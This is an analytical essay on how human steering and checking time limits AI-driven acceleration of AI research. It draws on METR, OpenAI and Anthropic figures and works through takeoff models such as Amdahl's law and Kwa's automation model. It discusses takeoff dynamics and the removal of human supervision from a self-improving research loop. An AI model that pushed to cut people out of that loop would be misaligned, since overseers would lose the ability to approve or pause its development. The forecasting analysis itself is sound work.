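According to METR's note, researchers can't yet convert horizons into time saved because they lack data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and working by hand on a task of a given length with a model of a given horizon. Collecting that data would require screen recordings or detailed logs, like those from the 2025 trial. Chat records alone are easier to collect but give only an upper limit on time saved, which is how METR treated its own analysis of 5,305 Claude Code sessions. Researchers would also have to repeat the measurement with each generation of models and include the hours spent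 by reviewers and by anyone who later corrects the work.

A forecaster could anticipate a sharp drop in human effort by tracking, for each kind of task, how much AI output people accept without checking and how many errors surface later. If unchecked output rises without a rise in later errors, human effort has fallen, but if both rise, workers have only passed the effort on to someone else. The software company that He and colleagues followed shows the first pattern. It approved more changes without comment, and the share it had to undo did not rise.

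## What this means for takeoff speed

The hours people spend directing AI tools and checking their work limit how much employers save in most jobs, but in AI research they also limit how fast the tools improve. When agents write code and run experiments, researchers can test more ideas in a year. Some of those ideas make the next AI model better, and that model then does more of the research. This could lead to rapid growth, which forecasters call a takeoff, though they disagree about how fast it would be. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which a takeoff compresses many years of progress into months.

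Suppose an improvement to a model takes 100 hours of human work, and each improvement lets AI take over a tenth of the remaining human work. Ten improvements then take 651 hours instead of 1,000, and the eleventh takes only 35. But if 60 of the 100 hours go into choosing problems, explaining them and checking results, and AI can't shorten that work, ten improvements take 861 hours. The time per improvement levels off at 60 hours, so the team never becomes more than 1.7 times as fast as it was at the start.

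### How the human share limits the loop

By Amdahl's law, if AI automates 80 per cent of the hours that research used to take, people still have to do a fifth of them and can become at most five times as fast. Automating another 18 per cent of the original hours leaves a fiftieth and raises the limit to 50 times.

These limits assume that work done by AI takes no human time. Suppose each hour of work handed to an agent needs six minutes of steering and checking. With 80 per cent of the work handed over, the limit falls from 5 to 3.6. With 98 per cent handed over, it falls from 50 to 8.5, because people spend most of their time supervising agents.

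The limits also assume that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. If an experiment becomes nearly free, a researcher can test twenty versions of an idea instead of two and get more out of each hour of thinking. How much this helps depends on how well extra experiments can replace good judgment. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If people's part was originally a share *h* of the hours, and agents do the rest *s* times faster, then

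speedup = (*h* + (1 − *h*) · *s*^(*σ* − 1))^(1/(*σ* − 1)).

When *σ* = 0, experiments cannot replace judgment at all, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The table assumes that agents are 100 times faster than people and that researchers divide their time optimally.

| How well experiments replace judgment | People's part was a fifth | People's part was a fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*σ* = 0) | 4.8× | 34× |
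| A little (*σ* = 1/3) | 8.7× | 60× |
| Fairly well (*σ* = 1) | 40× | 91× |

The middle row uses the same degree of substitution as another forecasting model, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Even a little substitution nearly doubles the speedup when people's share of the work was a fifth. But researchers can also choose a worse mix of tasks, for example by running experiments because they are easy to run rather than because the results matter.

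### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, twice the March figure, and their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The kind of work matters even more than its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

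A success rate does not show how much time people save. One way to estimate that is to apply Patwardhan and colleagues' routine of reviewing every output and redoing the failures by hand. If review at OpenAI also took 27 per cent of the time by hand, the results would be:

| Tasks | Success rate | Human time compared with working by hand | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours, March | 23% | 104% | 0.96× |
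| 2–4 hours, October | 46% | 81% | 1.23× |
| 4–8 hours, March | 13% | 114% | 0.88× |
| 4–8 hours, October | 35% | 92% | 1.09× |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 48% | 2.1× |
| Inference code | 25% | 102% | 0.98× |

On these assumptions, in March it took researchers slightly more time to hand an agent a two-to-four-hour task than to do it themselves, and in October it took a fifth less. The true savings are probably larger, because researchers can check many experiments against a measured result, repair partly finished work, and keep for themselves the tasks that agents usually fail at. But the table also leaves out the time spent writing instructions.

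That time is substantial on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Spending on agents has grown much faster than their success rate. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. In August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, the figure was 5.7 per researcher, though OpenAI may not have counted both in the same way. These totals include the time and money used on hopeless ideas.

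OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up to have the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent. Someone who sincerely gives that answer believes that 60 people with agents can do at least as much as 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7. As with other self-reports, nobody has tested this belief.

Some of the clearest time savings went to colleagues who used to help researchers. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for people whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and apparently did not move to another channel run by people. If agents now answer these questions correctly, total human effort has fallen by more than the researchers' own timesheets would show.

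The success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and those choices have changed. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, the rates would have risen even without better models. The figures also don't show how much the tasks contributed to better models. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

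### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI leads, meaning that AI completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Even if supervision took no time, this would make the work as a whole only 1.35 times as fast, provided that AI did not also speed up the other 74 per cent. AI certainly does speed up that remainder, so the 26 per cent figure is not comparable with OpenAI's success rates or with a measure of uplift.

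Anthropic's other figures, from Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself*, are larger. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

How much the increase in code overstates the gain in research depends on what else research needs. If the value of research is the square root of the product of code and other work, as in METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests, eight times as much code makes research 2.8 times as valuable. If AI also needs 1.5 times as many lines to do the same thing, the gain is 2.3 times. This leaves out AI's help with anything but code, and assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old. Some of it is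 less useful. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so probably nobody would have done it by hand.

In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects that the true increase was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found a similar survey in the company's February risk report of little use because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

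Claude does best on research with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Judgment is harder to measure. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments when a colleague had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the colleague's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 moments when the colleague had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A researcher can't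 tell in advance which kind of moment it is, so someone still has to evaluate the suggestions.

### An outside estimate of the pace

None of these figures shows whether AI models are improving faster. To find out, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

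*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the uncertainties. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. There was no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

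The company's own estimate of its progress had been slightly lower. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

Benchmark progress can double even when a lot of effort is wasted. A doubling means that AI's help outweighs the hours lost to reviewing bad code, at least on tasks with clear answers. It doesn't show how many human hours go into each improvement, and neither company publishes that number.

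### Takeoff models with a human share

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defined takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. Tasks in his model can replace one another only to a limited extent, so the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the others. Under strict Amdahl's law, automating 20 per cent of the work makes the whole at most 1.25 times as fast, a gain small enough that time spent checking and repairing the AI's output could hide it.

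The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will surpass the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. It comes from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant part of that shift came from assuming that AI speeds up research less, before it can do all the coding, than the earlier model did.

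METR's simplified version, by Thomas Kwa, has 8 parameters instead of 33. It assumes strict Amdahl's law, and that AI approaches full automation but never reaches it. Research output is

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* · *C*^*ζ*,

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *f* the share of tasks that AI has automated, and *C* the computing power. The human researchers concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating a share *f* is as good as multiplying their number by 1/(1 − *f*). The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and computing power contribute.

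The automated share grows with effective compute, which is computing power times software efficiency (*S*). The share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near 100 per cent. Software improvements also become harder to find as more are found, and an exponent *β* sets how much harder.

Kwa guessed that AI had automated 25 to 50 per cent of AI research by January 2026, an uplift of 1.33 to 2 times. The median simulation reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032. Kwa stresses that this forecasts the timing of automation, not takeoff, because the model leaves out research taste, the skill of picking good ideas. Superhuman taste could make the later stages faster.

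### What a slow start does to the forecast

The effect of a low early uplift is easy to work out in METR's model. If *u* is the uplift 1/(1 − *f*), the equations imply that

*u* − 1 = (*C* · *S* / *E*)^*v*,

where *E* is the effective compute at which AI automates half of research and *v* sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. The uplift above 1 therefore grows by a constant factor each time effective compute does. METR assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year for now and software efficiency fivefold, which together make 13-fold. With *v* in the middle of METR's range, the gain above 1 then grows about 2.5-fold a year.

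| Uplift in January 2026 | Uplift in January 2028 | 99% automation (uplift of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | Early 2031 |
| 1.6 | 4.6 | Autumn 2031 |
| 1.33 | 3.0 | Spring 2032 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | Autumn 2033 |
| 1.02 | 1.1 | Mid-2035 |

These dates are a little early because the calculation leaves out METR's assumption that computing power will grow more slowly after 2029. Halving the initial gain delays every later milestone by about nine months. The rise keeps the same shape, with uplift taking about five years to grow from 2 to 100 in every row.

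The model cannot represent a slowdown, because no automated share gives an uplift below 1. However, a slowdown's direct effect on progress would be small. If every researcher took 19 per cent longer on every task, as the developers in METR's early 2025 study did, and *α* were 0.21, the middle of METR's range, research output would fall by about 4 per cent, or two weeks of progress a year.

The same low figure has the opposite effect when a forecaster uses it to estimate a trend. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median value uplift was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, so the gain above 1 grew 3.3-fold in a year. If that growth continues, uplift reaches 100 around the start of 2030. If the respondents were too optimistic about 2025 and the true uplift then was 1.05, but 2 is right for 2026, the gain grew 20-fold and the trend reaches 100 in the autumn of 2027. If they were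 also too optimistic about 2026 and the true uplift that year was 1.3, the trend reaches 100 in mid-2029.

These dates rest on two uncertain survey answers, so they should not be treated as forecasts. But they show that evidence of early friction moves the date later only if the present uplift is also low. If researchers accept that AI now helps a lot, a worse start in 2025 means the uplift has grown faster since then.

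The full AI Futures model is even more sensitive to the shape of the trend. According to METR, the predicted date of fully automated coding moves from 2028 to 2049 when one parameter changes, the one that sets whether each doubling of time horizons is easier than the last. Kwa doubts that time horizons are defined well enough to settle that parameter, and uses uplift instead. Relying on uplift makes good measurements of human effort more valuable to forecasters, even when they show no gain.

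### The case for steady progress

People who expect steady progress can accept that AI will write almost all the code. They argue that research also needs judgment and computing power, which agents don't supply in proportion to the code. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in both January and August 2026, although their use had grown in every category. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

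The mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October show how results can be produced faster than they are checked. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Many of the results came with formal proofs, which a program can check. An AI laboratory has no such program to check whether a training method that works on a small model will work on a large one, so the only sure way to find out is to train the large model.

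OpenAI's records suggest that computing power is already scarce. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used to train it fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other projects took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently already had a queue of experiments, and faster coding would only have made it longer.

METR's equation leads to the same conclusion. With *α* at 0.21, making researchers 100 times as productive multiplies research output only 2.6-fold, because they would still share the same computers. At the top of METR's range, the gain is fivefold. Each doubling of software efficiency makes the next at least 23 per cent harder to achieve, but raises research output through automation by only about 5 per cent, or at most 18 per cent with the most favourable values. The loop therefore cannot keep accelerating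 by itself. Software still improves very quickly in the simulations because human staff and computing power keep growing, but its growth rate does not increase without limit.

Research outside AI companies follows a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and sets out scenarios for different fields. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the estimated gain at about twofold in computational fields with today's technology and up to 16-fold in the most optimistic scenario, with laboratory work limiting the gain in biology and chemistry. Training runs limit AI research in roughly the way laboratory work limits chemistry, though companies can buy more computers faster than chemists can speed up a reaction.

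The human share of the work may also last because people want it to. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach fully automated self-improvement safely, and that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. If a company requires a person to approve certain steps, better models alone will not remove the hours spent on approval.

### The case for a late and steep rise

The opposing argument is that steering and checking delay the acceleration without weakening it. While people are reading every line, models keep improving and companies keep buying chips. Once the models are reliable enough for people to stop reading, the human hours quickly disappear, as they did in rebuilding old games. By then, people have far more capable models and far more computers to work with in the time they have freed.

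With six minutes of supervision per delegated hour, a team that has handed over 98 per cent of its work is 8.5 times as fast as without AI. If automatic checks cut the six minutes to one, it becomes 27 times as fast, and if they remove supervision altogether, 50 times. These further speedups don't require a model with better ideas. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed code change, and found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. That is too few for engineers to stop reviewing, but the reviewer improves with each new model.

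Anthropic argues that the need for good ideas is less of an obstacle than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. After 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best possible result. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

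METR's assessment of Anthropic also suggests that METR's February model may give too little weight to labour. If progress sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. For labour alone to explain this with *α* at 0.21, researchers would have to be 13 times as productive. At the top of METR's range for *α*, they would have to be almost five times as productive, which is closer to what Anthropic's staff report. Either labour matters more than the model assumes, or progress on benchmarks overstates progress in research.

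The calculation also changes if AI needs no people at all, which METR's model assumes won't happen. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. By METR's equation, this raises research output by 16 per cent, or 27 per cent at the top of the range. The lowest estimate of how much harder each doubling makes the next is 23 per cent, so with a 27 per cent gain the loop could accelerate without more computers. AI researchers with better judgment than people would make acceleration more likely.

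METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. The two cases differ little over that period, because both allow for faster progress while people still do a large part of the work. They diverge once the human share falls to a few per cent, where there is the least evidence. Better measurements of the human hours per finished experiment, including review and failed attempts, could show whether supervision is shrinking along with the rest of the human work. If agents take over more of the work but each delegated hour still needs as many minutes of supervision, progress will be closer to the steady case.
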